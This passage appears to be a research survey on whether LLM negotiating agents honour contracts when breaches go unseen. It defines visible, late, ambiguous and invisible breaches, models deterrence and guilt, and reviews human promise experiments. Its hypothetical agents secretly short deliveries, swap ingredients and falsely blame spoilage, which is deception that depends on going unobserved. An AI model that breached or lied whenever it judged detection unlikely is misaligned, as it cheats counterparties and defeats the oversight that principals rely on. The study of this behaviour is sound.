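# Whether AI agents keep bargaining commitments when breaches go undetected

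## What it means to keep a promise nobody can check

AI agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly act for people and firms, and some negotiate with one another. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) recounts economists' speculation that such agents could make deals far cheaper to reach and tailor them much more closely to each case. But a deal is only worth having if both sides carry it out. Courts, reputation, the hope of further business and ordinary honesty all help people keep their deals, though only honesty can work when nobody notices a breach. It is an open question whether AI agents have anything that serves the same purpose.

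A company might want a caterer to deliver 100 meals every other week, with an AI agent negotiating for each side. The agents agree on $10 a meal, with $1,000 due the week before each delivery. When the caterer's agent then orders ingredients, it could buy enough for only 80 meals and save the cost of the other 20.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, simulated a deal much like this one as two games. In the negotiation game, a customer and a supplier trade proposals for up to 50 rounds and either accept a contract or walk away. In the performance game, they operate under the contract for eleven weeks, which alternate between payment and production, and they cannot renegotiate. Nothing in this second game forces either agent to do what it agreed to. The split matters because one agent may bargain hard and then honour the contract,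 while another concedes generous terms and never delivers them, and a test that scores only the agreed price cannot tell them apart.

An *LLM agent* is a large language model set up to act towards a goal, here negotiating and then acting on the result. Its *principal* is the person or firm it negotiates for, and its *counterparty* is the other side of the deal. A *commitment*, or promise, is a statement that one will act in a certain way, made to another party who may rely on it. A *breach* is an action that departs from one's commitment, whether or not anyone notices. *Unilateral defection* means breaching an agreement that the counterparty has so far kept, so a customer who stops paying after the meals stop coming has not defected unilaterally.

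In early work on software agents, according to *Empty Commitments* (2026), "commitment" meant an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and it later came to mean a relation between agents. The later sense is the relevant one for bargaining, because a promise is made to someone. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), people owe the duty to keep a promise to the person they promised, not to everyone equally, and on most accounts that person can release them from it. So if the customer's agent writes back that 80 meals are enough this week, delivering 80 is not a breach.

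It also helps to set aside promises the speaker could never have kept. If the caterer's kitchen can make only 80 meals, its agent was at fault when it agreed to 100. The harder cases are those in which the agent could deliver but has a reason not to.

A promise to the counterparty is also different from a duty to the principal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, counts it as a breach if an agent accepts a deal worse than its principal's walk-away value, agrees to something without the approval it needed, or gives away sensitive information. The caterer's agent could avoid all three and still break its promise by sending 80 meals, and its principal might be pleased with the result.

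Finally, *cheap talk* is talk that binds nobody and, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) define it in *Cheap Talk*, does not directly affect payoffs. It can still affect them a good deal indirectly, because listeners respond to it. In their example, a job applicant tells a firm whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in a job that does not suit her, the firm can believe her, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says. Without some form of enforcement, the caterer's promise looks more like the second case, because a caterer who means to deliver 100 meals and one who means to deliver 80 both want the customer to expect 100.

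### Four degrees of visibility

What happens to the caterer after a short delivery depends on what the customer learns, and on when.

Suppose the customer's staff count the meals as they arrive and find 80, with several weeks left in the contract. This breach is *seen and punishable*. The customer's agent can take $200 off the next payment or end the arrangement. Sajja and colleagues allow for both kinds of clause in contracts, including a "grim trigger", which ends all dealings after a single violation.

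The shortfall could instead come in the final delivery, when the customer has already paid, the two firms will not deal with each other again, and nobody else will hear of it. The staff count 80 meals and know exactly what has happened, but they have nothing left to withhold. This breach is *seen too late*, meaning that the other side observes it when it can no longer respond. The customer's agent can commit the same kind of breach by keeping the last payment if it falls due after the last delivery. Timing alone does not put a breach in this category, since a breach in the last week can still be punished if the victim can sue or warn other customers.

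In a third version 80 meals arrive in the middle of the contract, together with a message that some of the vegetables spoiled. Perhaps they did. An *ambiguous breach* is one whose result the other side sees but cannot tell from bad luck. The simulation by Sajja and colleagues has this feature built in: both agents see the contract, the payments and the deliveries, but only the supplier sees its stock, the current price of ingredients and how much has spoiled. Their definition of compliance leaves room for accidents as well. They treat a contract as a constraint *C* on the whole course of events, and a way of acting counts as compliant if

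P(*C* is satisfied) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small tolerated chance of failure, 5% in their tests. A supplier who plans properly can therefore comply in this sense and still come up short now and then. The customer may punish every shortfall, in which case it sometimes punishes bad luck, or it may accept excuses, in which case a dishonest supplier has somewhere to hide.

In the last version, the contract calls for organic vegetables at an extra dollar a meal, but the caterer's agent buys ordinary ones. All 100 meals arrive on time, the diners cannot taste the difference, and nobody inspects the kitchen. The customer has received less than it paid for and has no reason to suspect it. This is an *invisible breach*, one that the other side never learns about.

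An agent's choice depends on what it expects others to see, which may differ from what they actually see. An agent that wrongly expects a hidden inspection will act as though its breach could be punished, so an experimenter studying invisible breaches has to make sure the agent understands that they are invisible. "Invisible" here means invisible to the counterparty. The caterer may have a full log of what its agent ordered, and if the caterer would object to the substitution, the agent is still being watched.

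The later sections place each study on this scale. Two experiments described as removing punishment test different things if the victim sees the breach in one and never learns of it in the other.

### Enforcement and motive

The caterer's agent might send the full 100 meals for two broad reasons. The first is *external enforcement*, which is anything outside the agent that would leave it worse off for breaching, such as penalties, lost trade, lost reputation, or a third party like a court. It works when the agent expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain. The second is an *internal motive*, a disposition to keep commitments even when the agent would lose nothing by breaking them.

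Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Thomas Hobbes's account alongside David Hume's. Hobbes thought that "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed without fear of some coercive power, so anyone who performs first where no such power exists puts himself at the other party's mercy. Hume also began with self-interest, since people soon learn that everyone does better when everyone keeps agreements, but he held that a moral sentiment then gives them a further reason to keep their word. Hobbes would therefore expect the organic meals to contain ordinary vegetables, though on Hume's account they might contain organic ones.

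An internal motive for keeping a promise can take different forms. The caterer's agent might be disposed not to let down a customer who is counting on it, or not to go against its own word, whatever the customer expects. Philosophers have distinguished these motives using the case of a promise made on a desert island to someone who then dies. Nobody is left to be disappointed, so theories that derive the duty from the promisee's expectations have trouble explaining why the promise still seems to bind. The invisible breach is a less extreme case, because the customer is alive and expects organic food but will never feel let down.

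Saying that an AI agent has a "motive" need not imply that it has feelings. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a study of LLM agents that haggle over prices, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) say that readers should take words such as "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors when applied to these systems. "Internal motive" can likewise mean a stable pattern in what an agent does when breach carries no penalty. Instructions are harder to classify. If the caterer tells its agent to honour every contract, the instruction comes from outside the model but adds no penalty for breach. An agent that then delivers in full has shown that it follows its principal, and it might have breached if told to.

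Watching an agent keep its word under supervision shows little about why it does so. When the customer counts the meals and the next payment is at stake, an agent with a strong internal motive sends 100 meals, and so does an agent that cares only about the payment. The two behave differently only when a breach would go unpunished, so most of the evidence about motive comes from cases where a breach would be noticed too late, ambiguous or invisible.

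Full delivery is better evidence that an agent is committed to its promise when a breach would be invisible than when it would be ambiguous or come in the last week of a deal. An agent that delivers in full in the last week has no penalty to fear, but the customer will still see what it did, and that may matter to the agent. If a breach would be ambiguous, some risk of punishment usually remains. Only an invisible breach avoids both being punished and being seen. Even then, the agent might deliver in full because it never noticed it could do otherwise, so a careful experiment also checks that the agent understood its options.

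The most useful comparison puts the same agent in the same deal and changes only whether the counterparty can see a breach. If an agent kept 95 of 100 promises when breach was punishable and 60 of 100 when it was invisible (invented figures), enforcement would account for the difference of 35, and at most 60 could be credited to an internal motive.

### Broken promises that harm nobody

Counting how often agents depart from what they announced does not give a rate of exploitation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses several simple games in which each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses what to do. In one of these, the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets $0. A player who does not volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does, but loses $5 if nobody does.

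Suppose three players all announce that they will volunteer, but one quietly stays out. She gets $1 instead of $0, and the other two get $0 either way, so she has broken her word without leaving anyone worse off. If she had been the only one to announce that she would volunteer, staying out would have cost every player dearly, including her.

Shi and colleagues therefore sort departures by their effect on the player and on the group:

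| Type of departure | Player's own payoff | Group's welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win-win | rises | does not fall |
| Selfish | rises | falls |
| Altruistic | does not rise | rises |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | does not rise |

In their Public Goods game, players put tokens into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. If one of three players announces five tokens but contributes none, this selfish departure gains that player 2.5 tokens compared with keeping the commitment, and each of the others loses 2.5.

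This sorting improves on a bare count, but it has two limits for bargaining. First, it assumes that everyone else does what they announced. If all three volunteers make the same "harmless" switch, nobody volunteers and each of them loses $5. Second, the group can gain while one member loses. Suppose ingredient prices jump, so that each meal now costs the caterer $15 to make, while the customer values it at $12. By skipping 20 meals that the customer has already paid for, the caterer saves $300 and the customer loses $240. Together they are $60 better off, but the customer has still been cheated. To show exploitation in a two-party deal, a study has to report how the breach affected the party that kept its side.

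### Lying about facts

Agents can also deceive each other without breaking any promise. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00, so any price in between suits both. If the seller falsely claims that it cannot go below $1.80, and the buyer believes this and pays $1.80, the seller has gained by lying about its own position. But it hands over the rice as agreed, so there is no breach.

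Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, explains the difference by arguing that an assertion expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention. On his account, a promise is a lie only if the speaker does not intend to keep it or believes that he will not. Lying and promise-breaking can therefore each occur without the other. A caterer who means to send 100 meals, but later gives in to temptation and sends fewer, has broken a promise without lying. If he plans from the start to send 80, but sends 100 because the customer turns out to be counting, he has lied and still kept his promise. The philosopher J. L. Austin, by contrast, held at one point that an insincere promise is deceitful but "not a lie". Shi and colleagues use the word much more loosely, calling every departure from an announcement a lie, whatever the agent intended when it made the announcement.

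A researcher can show that an LLM agent broke an agreement by comparing the agreement with what the agent did afterward. To show that the promise was insincere, she also needs evidence of what the agent was disposed to do when it made the promise.

Experimenters who work with people have for some time distinguished messages about private information from promises about actions. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2012), in *Lying About What You Know or What You Do?*, sort earlier experiments by this distinction. In the game they designed, one player knows how much a joint project will return, and her partner cannot see what she contributes. She can send a message about either the return or her own contribution. Standard theory predicts that this choice should make no difference, because both messages are cheap talk and she can use either to lure her partner into contributing alone.

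In real dealings, breaking a promise and lying often occur together, especially when the breach is ambiguous. If a caterer's agent cooks only 80 of the promised meals to save money and then reports that the vegetables spoiled, the short delivery is the breach and the report is a lie about a fact. A study has to score both the deliveries and the honesty of the messages to detect both.

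## Theory: what could hold an agent to a deal when breach is hidden

### When self-interest is enough

Suppose the caterer's agent cares only about profit. Each honest delivery earns it *v*, and a single breach earns it an extra *g* that week. The customer detects the breach with probability *p* and, if it does, never buys again. The agent values profit from the next delivery at δ times the same profit today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A δ below 1 can reflect impatience or the chance that the trade ends for an unrelated reason. A perfectly patient agent would have a δ of 0.9 if the trade had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each delivery.

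All future trade is then worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

A breach loses this with probability *p*, so the agent keeps the deal if

pδv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

If v = 10, g = 20 and δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 90 and the expected loss from a breach is 90*p*, which reaches 20 when *p* is about 0.22. The customer therefore needs to catch only about two in nine breaches. This calculation covers a single breach, which is enough because cheating every week until caught beats honesty only if cheating once does.

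Sajja and colleagues prove a version of this result for the case in which both sides always learn of a violation. In their notation an agent earns *R* per contract if both sides comply, *T* if it alone cheats, and *P* if both cheat, and compliance can be an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Here *T* − *R* is *g* and *T* − *P* is *g* + *v*, so the agent keeps the deal only if *δ* is at least 20/30, or about 0.67. Below that, even certain detection does not deter breach.

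| Discount factor δ | Value of future trade | Lowest *p* that keeps the agent honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | none |
| 0.67 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 0.02 |

Rare inspections can be enough to hold a patient agent to a deal. But if there are no inspections (*p* = 0), the expected loss from a breach is zero however much the agent values the future, so it breaches for any positive gain.

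In the last delivery, *p* stops mattering because there is no future trade to lose. For an agent of this kind, a breach that the customer sees too late is as safe as one it never sees.

A known end date can also lead to breaches earlier in the contract. If the last payment is due after the last delivery, a customer that cares only about money will not pay it. A caterer that expects this will not make the last delivery, so the customer has no reason to make the previous payment, and so on back to the first week. This happens only if each side is sure that the other is purely self-interested and reasons the same way. Sajja and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the two agents will contract with each other forever.

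### Bigger penalties and honest accidents

If detection is unlikely, one remedy is a harsher penalty. The economist Gary Becker made the classic case for this. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than his other options. An offence that brings in *Y* and carries a fine *f* with probability *p* is worth

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

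where *U* is the offender's utility. A higher fine can therefore offset a lower chance of conviction. If offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, and a government could save on police by making *p* tiny and *f* enormous. Becker notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to do something like this.

A customer who can only punish a breach by ceasing to buy can't impose a loss greater than 90, the value of future trade. If a court would also enforce a penalty of 910, the total loss rises to 1,000 and the required *p* falls from 0.22 to 0.02. But Becker's argument needs some chance of detection, however small, because a fine of any size deters nobody if the probability of detection is zero.

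Ambiguous breaches raise a different problem, since the customer sees the short delivery but not its cause. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study this problem in cartels whose firms agree to hold back output to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, which may fall because a rival has cheated or because demand is weak. In their model, firms respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war that lasts for a set time. The threat of these wars deters firms from cheating, but the wars still break out when demand is weak enough to trigger them. According to Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, the best symmetric arrangements of this type can be quite simple, with firms only ever producing one of two quantities.

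The caterer's case shows how much accidents cost. Suppose the customer ends the trade after any short delivery. An honest caterer comes up short by bad luck with probability *a*, and one that breaches comes up short with probability *b*. Honest trade is now worth less, because it may end through nobody's fault:

V = v/(1 − δ(1 − a)).

A breach adds only b − a to the chance of losing that trade, so the caterer stays honest if δ(b − a)V ≥ g. Without accidents, b had to be at least about 0.22. It has to be at least about 0.37 if one honest delivery in twenty goes wrong, and about 0.52 if one in ten does. Accidents weaken deterrence by reducing the value of future trade and by bringing an honest caterer's chance of losing it closer to a dishonest one's. A customer that forgives some shortfalls preserves more of that value but also leaves some breaches unpunished.

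### Guilt that needs no witness

None of this can protect a promise when *p* is 0, so whatever does protect it has to come from the agent's own preferences. Guilt is one candidate. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, model it as a dislike of giving other people less than they expected. If the other player expected to receive *E* and actually receives *m*, the shortfall is

D = max(0, E − m).

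A player with *simple guilt* subtracts θ times the shortfall from his material payoff, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg count only the part of the shortfall that the player could have avoided. For example, the caterer feels no guilt about ten meals that would have spoiled whatever it did.

If the whole shortfall is avoidable, the caterer keeps the deal when

pδv/(1 − δ) + θD ≥ g.

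Suppose a breach leaves the customer 15 short of what it expected. At *p* = 0, the agent needs 15θ ≥ 20, so θ must be at least 1.33. At *p* = 0.1, the threat of losing future trade contributes 9, so guilt has to supply only 11, and a θ of about 0.73 is enough. Weak enforcement and moderate guilt can therefore protect a deal together even when neither is enough alone.

A θ of 1.33 is quite demanding, since the agent must be willing to give up $1.33 of its own money to spare the customer an unexpected loss of $1. The figure is above 1 because this breach earns the caterer more than it costs the customer. If the customer would lose $40 instead, a θ of 0.5 would be enough. Guilt aversion is therefore better at preventing breaches that destroy value than breaches that mostly move money from one party to the other.

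Guilt aversion also depends on what the caterer believes the customer expects. If the caterer thinks the customer has written off 10 of the 15, *D* is 5 and θ has to be at least 4. If the caterer thinks the customer expects nothing from the deal, no θ is large enough, because cheating wouldn't let the customer down. A promise can help by raising expectations, but only if the customer believes it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove a general version of this point for games where everyone moves at once and chance plays no part. If selfish players each choose a definite action and none has a reason to change it, that outcome remains stable when the players feel guilt. Guilt can therefore sustain honest dealing but not start it among people who expect the worst of each other.

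In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) subtract a guilt penalty of this form from learning agents' rewards.

### Guilt that needs a witness

If ordinary vegetables make the meals worth less to the customer than it expected, a caterer with simple guilt is bothered by the shortfall whether or not anybody notices. Battigalli and Dufwenberg contrast this with *guilt from blame*, in which a player is bothered when others conclude afterwards that he was willing to let them down.

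Their first example separates the two kinds of guilt. Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide at the same time whether to steal it. If only one of them steals, that person gets the $2, and if both do, they get $1 each. Cleo sees that her money is gone but not who took it.

Suppose neither is expected to steal, and Ann considers taking the money. With simple guilt, she gains $2 and suffers a loss of 2θ, so she won't steal if θ is above 1. With guilt from blame, her loss depends on how strongly Cleo suspects her. Cleo thinks it much more likely that one person stole than that both did, so the probabilities she assigns to Ann and Bob having stolen add up to about 100%, and at least one of them is no more than 50%. That person loses at most θ by stealing, which isn't enough to deter them unless θ is at least 2. When θ is between 1 and 2, honesty is therefore stable with simple guilt but not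 with guilt from blame.

Guilt from blame can even push someone towards the worse action. In another of their examples, Ann learns whether conditions are good or bad, then chooses to go "in" or stay "out". Going in gives Bob $8 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones, while staying out always gives him $2. Ann has no money at stake. In bad conditions, staying out is better for Bob. But if Ann fears blame and Bob would take the $2 as a sign that she had kept him from getting $8, she goes in and leaves him with nothing. A caterer with the same fear might hide a real accident because an honest report would look like an excuse.

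Guilt from blame gives the caterer no reason to avoid an invisible breach. The customer has the same information whether or not the vegetables were organic, so it blames the caterer equally in both cases. A suspicious customer may blame the caterer a lot, but honesty wouldn't reduce that blame. If the caterer instead breaches visibly in the last delivery, the customer counts 80 meals and knows whom to blame, so guilt from blame can apply in full even though the customer can no longer punish the caterer.

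The model does not quite cover the organic vegetables example, because Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume that every player observes his own material payoff. Under that assumption, a victim always learns how much he received, even if he doesn't learn who is responsible. A customer who can't taste the difference doesn't learn how much he received. The definition of simple guilt still applies without this assumption, but their proofs that the two kinds of guilt sometimes lead to the same behaviour rely on it.

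### Disliking to break one's word

An agent might also dislike going against its own promise, whatever anybody expects. If it gives this a fixed cost *k*, the full condition becomes

pδv/(1 − δ) + θD + k ≥ g.

An agent with a θ of 1 and no fear of detection would need a *k* of at least 5 in the catering case. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) develops a related but more general idea, in which players dislike breaking a norm. It uses this dislike to explain why people in experiments cooperate against their material interest. Such a player might care about the norm of keeping promises.

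An agent that keeps one promise when a breach would be hidden may be avoiding guilt or may dislike breaking its word. A caterer with a θ of 1.4 and a *k* of 0 delivers in full, and so does one with a θ of 0 and a *k* of 20. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing what the customer expects while keeping the promise the same. Suppose both caterers learn that the customer expects little from any supplier, so *D* is only 5. The first caterer's guilt from cheating is now 7, which is too little to stop it, while the second still keeps its word. The reverse test removes the promise and keeps the expectation. If the customer assumes the food is organic because its previous caterer's always was, a guilt-averse caterer that knows this has a reason to use organic vegetables. A caterer that only minds breaking its word has no such reason, because it made no promise to use them.

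The size of the harm can also help distinguish guilt from a fixed dislike of lying. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) discuss a game in which one player knows what two options pay and sends a message about them to another player, who then chooses one. In two versions of the game, a successful lie earns the sender $1, but it costs the receiver $1 in one version and $10 in the other. A fixed dislike of lying gives the sender the same reason to be honest in both, whereas guilt gives a much stronger reason when the receiver stands to lose $10. Battigalli and colleagues argue that simple guilt can explain the main pattern in the results, and also why a professional poker player who says he never lies away from the table lies cheerfully about the hand he just held.

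This clue is weaker than the tests that change expectations, because an agent that dislikes breaking its word might mind a large breach more than a small one. Both motives would then grow with the size of the breach, and researchers could separate them only by changing expectations or whether there was a promise at all.

How much each motive can contribute depends on what the other side sees:

| Breach | Fear of losing trade | Guilt from blame | Simple guilt | Cost of breaking one's word |
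| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen and punishable | full | full | full | full |
| Seen too late | none | full | full | full |
| Ambiguous | reduced | usually reduced | full | full |
| Invisible | none | none | full | full |

### The Foole and the sensible knave

Philosophers asked long before economists did whether a purely self-interested person has any reason to keep a promise he could safely break. Hobbes discussed the question in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks edition). He imagines a fool, usually spelled "Foole", who says it is reasonable to keep agreements when doing so benefits him and to break them when it doesn't.

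Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already performed or where some power can force performance, so it covers a caterer whose customer has paid in advance. He argues that nobody can survive without allies, and that a man who breaks an agreement declares that he thinks such conduct reasonable. No group that understood this would take him in or keep him. If he prospers anyway, he does so "by the errors of other men", which he could not have foreseen or relied on. His breach was still foolish, because a sensible person would have expected it to end in ruin.

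This resembles Becker's argument with a very large penalty. If losing one's allies is a loss of 10,000, any chance of detection above 0.002 outweighs a gain of 20. An agent that believes its breach is invisible may be wrong, and even a small error can make the breach a bad gamble. But Hobbes's argument depends on others learning from the breach what kind of person committed it. If the Foole can be certain that nobody will ever find out, Hobbes has no answer to him based on self-interest.

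Hume came close to conceding this in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" accepts honesty as the best general policy but makes an exception when he can profit without doing much damage. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an argument to satisfy him. He replies that honest people feel an aversion to treachery and value their peace of mind, which in the terms above means they have a θ or a *k* above zero. Hearing about these feelings does not give them to someone who lacks them. Hume also observes that knaves who mean to cheat only in moderation and in secret tend to give in to temptation and get caught, which is again a point about misjudging *p*.

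### Letting others see what kind of agent one is

Two later arguments are meant to show that honesty benefits an agent even if none of its breaches would be detected. Both depend on others being able to judge the agent's character without seeing what it does. For example, a customer who can't check a caterer's vegetables might still be good at judging whether the caterer is honest.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most at each moment. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when cheating would benefit him more. If others can tell the two apart, they make deals with the constrained maximiser and turn the other away, so the constrained maximiser ends up better off despite forgoing the gains from cheating.

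The economist Robert Frank reached a similar conclusion in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argues that emotions such as guilt can hold people to deals that calculation alone would lead them to break. A person who would feel terrible about cheating is a safe partner, and involuntary signs such as blushing or a change of voice help others to recognise him because they are hard to fake. In Frank's account, people don't have to choose to be honest for the benefits, since evolution and upbringing can make them so.

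Sajja and colleagues turn Gauthier's idea into a theorem about contracts. One agent plans either to comply or to exploit, and the other learns the plan before deciding whether to sign. Suppose both would gain from an honest deal, and the second agent would rather have no deal than be exploited. The second agent then signs only if the first plans to comply, so the first does better by planning to comply. The theorem assumes that the first agent is *resolute*, meaning that it carries out its plan even if it could gain more by cheating once the deal is signed.

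Unlike the threat of lost trade, this works in the last round, because a customer that plans to withhold the final payment reveals its plan at signing just as clearly as one that plans never to pay. It would also work when the breach itself is invisible, because the other party can still see the plan.

Sajja and colleagues point out that small breaches can still occur. Suppose the customer values a meal made with ordinary vegetables at $12 and the contract price is $11. It would sign even if it knew that the caterer planned to swap the ingredients, because it would still gain $1 a meal. The threat to walk away only prevents breaches that would leave the victim worse off than having no contract.

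Resoluteness also faces a philosophical objection. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. One can therefore accept that becoming an honest person is in one's interest without accepting that each honest act against one's interest is rational. For predicting what an agent will do, however, whether it will carry out its plan matters more than whether doing so is rational.

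### When character can't be seen

Neither argument works if others can't read the agent's character at all. The theorem assumes perfect reading, but it is easy to relax. Suppose a single honest deal earns the caterer 10 more than no deal, and cheating earns it 30 more. The customer recognises a caterer that plans to cheat with probability *d* and refuses to sign. Planning to be honest is then at least as good if

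10 ≥ 30(1 − d),

so *d* has to be at least two-thirds. This is the same number as the lowest workable δ when detection was certain, and for a similar reason. In both cases the caterer weighs an extra 20 against the risk of getting nothing, and the only difference is whether the customer refuses to deal before the breach or after it.

Customers may also turn away honest caterers by mistake. If they turn away one in ten, honesty earns 9 on average, and *d* has to be at least 0.7 to keep cheating from earning more. If customers can't tell honest caterers from dishonest ones and turn both away equally often, cheating earns three times as much as honesty, however strict the customers are.

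Without that ability, honest agents also lose business because of dishonest ones. Suppose a customer gains 10 from an honest caterer and loses 20 to a cheat. Signing with a stranger is worthwhile only if at least two-thirds of caterers are honest. As long as that is so, cheats earn more than honest caterers, and if the more profitable type spreads, the honest share falls until customers stop signing. Frank describes a similar process and argues that honest people can survive if others can identify them with some effort. When nearly everyone is honest, few people bother to check, so cheats do well and multiply until checking becomes worthwhile again.

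These results concern whether an honest character is profitable, not whether an agent that has one keeps its promises. A caterer with a θ of 1.4 keeps the invisible promise even if no customer can tell that it will, though it earns less than a knave would. Gauthier and Frank's arguments bear on where honest agents would come from. If nobody can tell an honest agent from a dishonest one, a principal that cares only about profit would do better to send the dishonest one. If honest agents still appear in that setting, something other than the principal's profit must have made them honest.

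It is unclear how a customer could learn to judge character when breaches are invisible. Sajja and colleagues suggest that past conduct could reveal an agent's plans, but a caterer that has swapped the vegetables unnoticed for years has the same record as an honest one. Frank's partial answer, which is close to Hume's remark about knaves, is that people who are honest only out of prudence tend to give in to immediate temptation and sooner or later get caught, so a long clean record is some evidence of real honesty. Such a record would be weaker evidence about an agent that calculated the odds well and cheated only when it was safe. Sajja and colleagues also suggest that AI agents might simulate one another before signing, which would not depend on anyone having caught a past breach.

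## Experiments on people: promises and guilt

Economists look for these motives by having strangers play short games for money. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game that several later experiments adapt. The first player chooses Out, which ends the game with $5 for each player, or In, which lets the second player choose whether to roll a die.

| First player | Second player | Die | First player gets | Second player gets |
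| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out | no effect | no effect | $5 | $5 |
| In | Don't Roll | no effect | $0 | $14 |
| In | Roll | 1 | $0 | $10 |
| In | Roll | 2 to 6 | $12 | $10 |

Rolling costs the second player $4 and gives the first player $10 on average. A purely selfish second player never rolls. A first player who expects this chooses Out, so both get $5 when they could have averaged $10 each.

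### A breach that looks like bad luck

The experimenters used a die to hide the second player's choice. A first player who chose In and got nothing may have had a selfish partner or an unlucky roll, and they never told her which. They also rolled a die for every second player, including those who had chosen Don't Roll, so that nobody else in the room could tell them apart. Choosing Don't Roll after promising to roll was therefore an ambiguous breach. Unlike the caterer's customer, the first player couldn't have punished even a breach she was sure of, because she and her partner played only once.

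In some sessions, the second player could first send the first player a free-form written message. Without messages, 20 of 45 second players (44%) chose Roll, and with messages 28 of 42 (67%) did. Charness and Dufwenberg then raised the payoff for Out to $7 each, which made trusting the second player less attractive. Fewer second players rolled in this version, but messages had about the same effect, raising the share from 25% to 49%. Messages from the first player did not help, as only 39% of second players rolled after receiving one.

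Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent to roll as a promise. Thirty-eight of the 48 second players who made one (79%) rolled, compared with 14 of the 43 (33%) who could have promised but didn't. One second player wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" and then did not roll, while another admitted "I have no way of assuring you that I will roll" but rolled.

The gap between 79% and 33% probably overstates the effect of a promise, because people who plan to keep the money may prefer not to promise anything. In the $7 version, only 4 of the 25 who made no promise rolled (16%), compared with 25% when nobody could send a message. Comparing sessions with and without messages is more reliable, because players did not choose their type of session. This comparison suggests that being able to write to the other player raises cooperation by a little over 20 percentage points.

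The die only partly hid a broken promise. Across the two versions, 38 first players received a promise and chose In, and 8 of their partners broke the promise. The other 30 partners rolled, and about 5 of them would be expected to roll a 1, which also left the first player with nothing. So 8 of the roughly 13 first players who got nothing after a promise had a partner who broke it. A first player who got nothing therefore had good reason to be suspicious, and a second player who disliked being blamed had some reason to roll.

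Second players might also have kept their promises to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, in which the experimenters could not link choices to people either. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, which makes this explanation unlikely.

### Does the promise matter, or the expectation?

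Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by guilt aversion. On this account, a promise leads the first player to expect more, and the second player rolls to avoid letting her down. To test this, after everyone had chosen, the researchers asked the first players to guess what share of second players had rolled. They then asked the second players to guess the average answer of the first players who had chosen In, and paid $5 for each guess that came close. In the $5 version with messages from the second player, those who rolled put the average at 73%, and those who didn't put it at 45%. Those who rolled also guessed higher in the other four treatments.

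Guilt aversion predicts this pattern, but it could also arise if second players' choices shaped their guesses. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. A second player who has decided to roll may assume that most others will roll too, and that first players expect this. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

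Second players may also keep a promise to roll because they dislike breaking their word. The promise raises the first player's expectations too, so the experiment can't easily separate this dislike from guilt about disappointing the first player. Charness and Dufwenberg argue for guilt by comparing second players who made the same guess about what was expected of them. Those who could send a message were no more likely to roll than those who could only receive one. But the comparison covers only 88 second players, and their guesses may reflect what they had already chosen.

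Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two motives by switching some players' partners after the players had exchanged messages. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds, each with a different partner. Roll and Don't Roll paid the same amounts as before, but in euros, and players could not stay out. The two players in each pair exchanged short messages before learning which of them would decide whether to roll. Most promised to roll if chosen. The computer then picked the decider and, in half of the pairs, gave that person a new partner who had exchanged messages with someone else.

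The deciders knew whether they had a new partner and could read that partner's earlier conversation, which they did 96% of the time. The partners weren't told of the switch, so those who had received a promise expected just as much from a new decider as from the person who had made it. The partners learned only their own payoff, so if a decider broke a promise, the partner again couldn't be sure of it.

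The table shows how often deciders rolled and, in brackets, how strongly they thought their partner expected them to, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the decider had told the original partner | Kept the original partner | New partner with a promise from someone else | New partner with no promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promised to roll | 73% (0.80) | 54% (0.76) | 52% (0.62) |
| Did not promise | 52% (0.60) | 54% (0.70) | 56% (0.58) |

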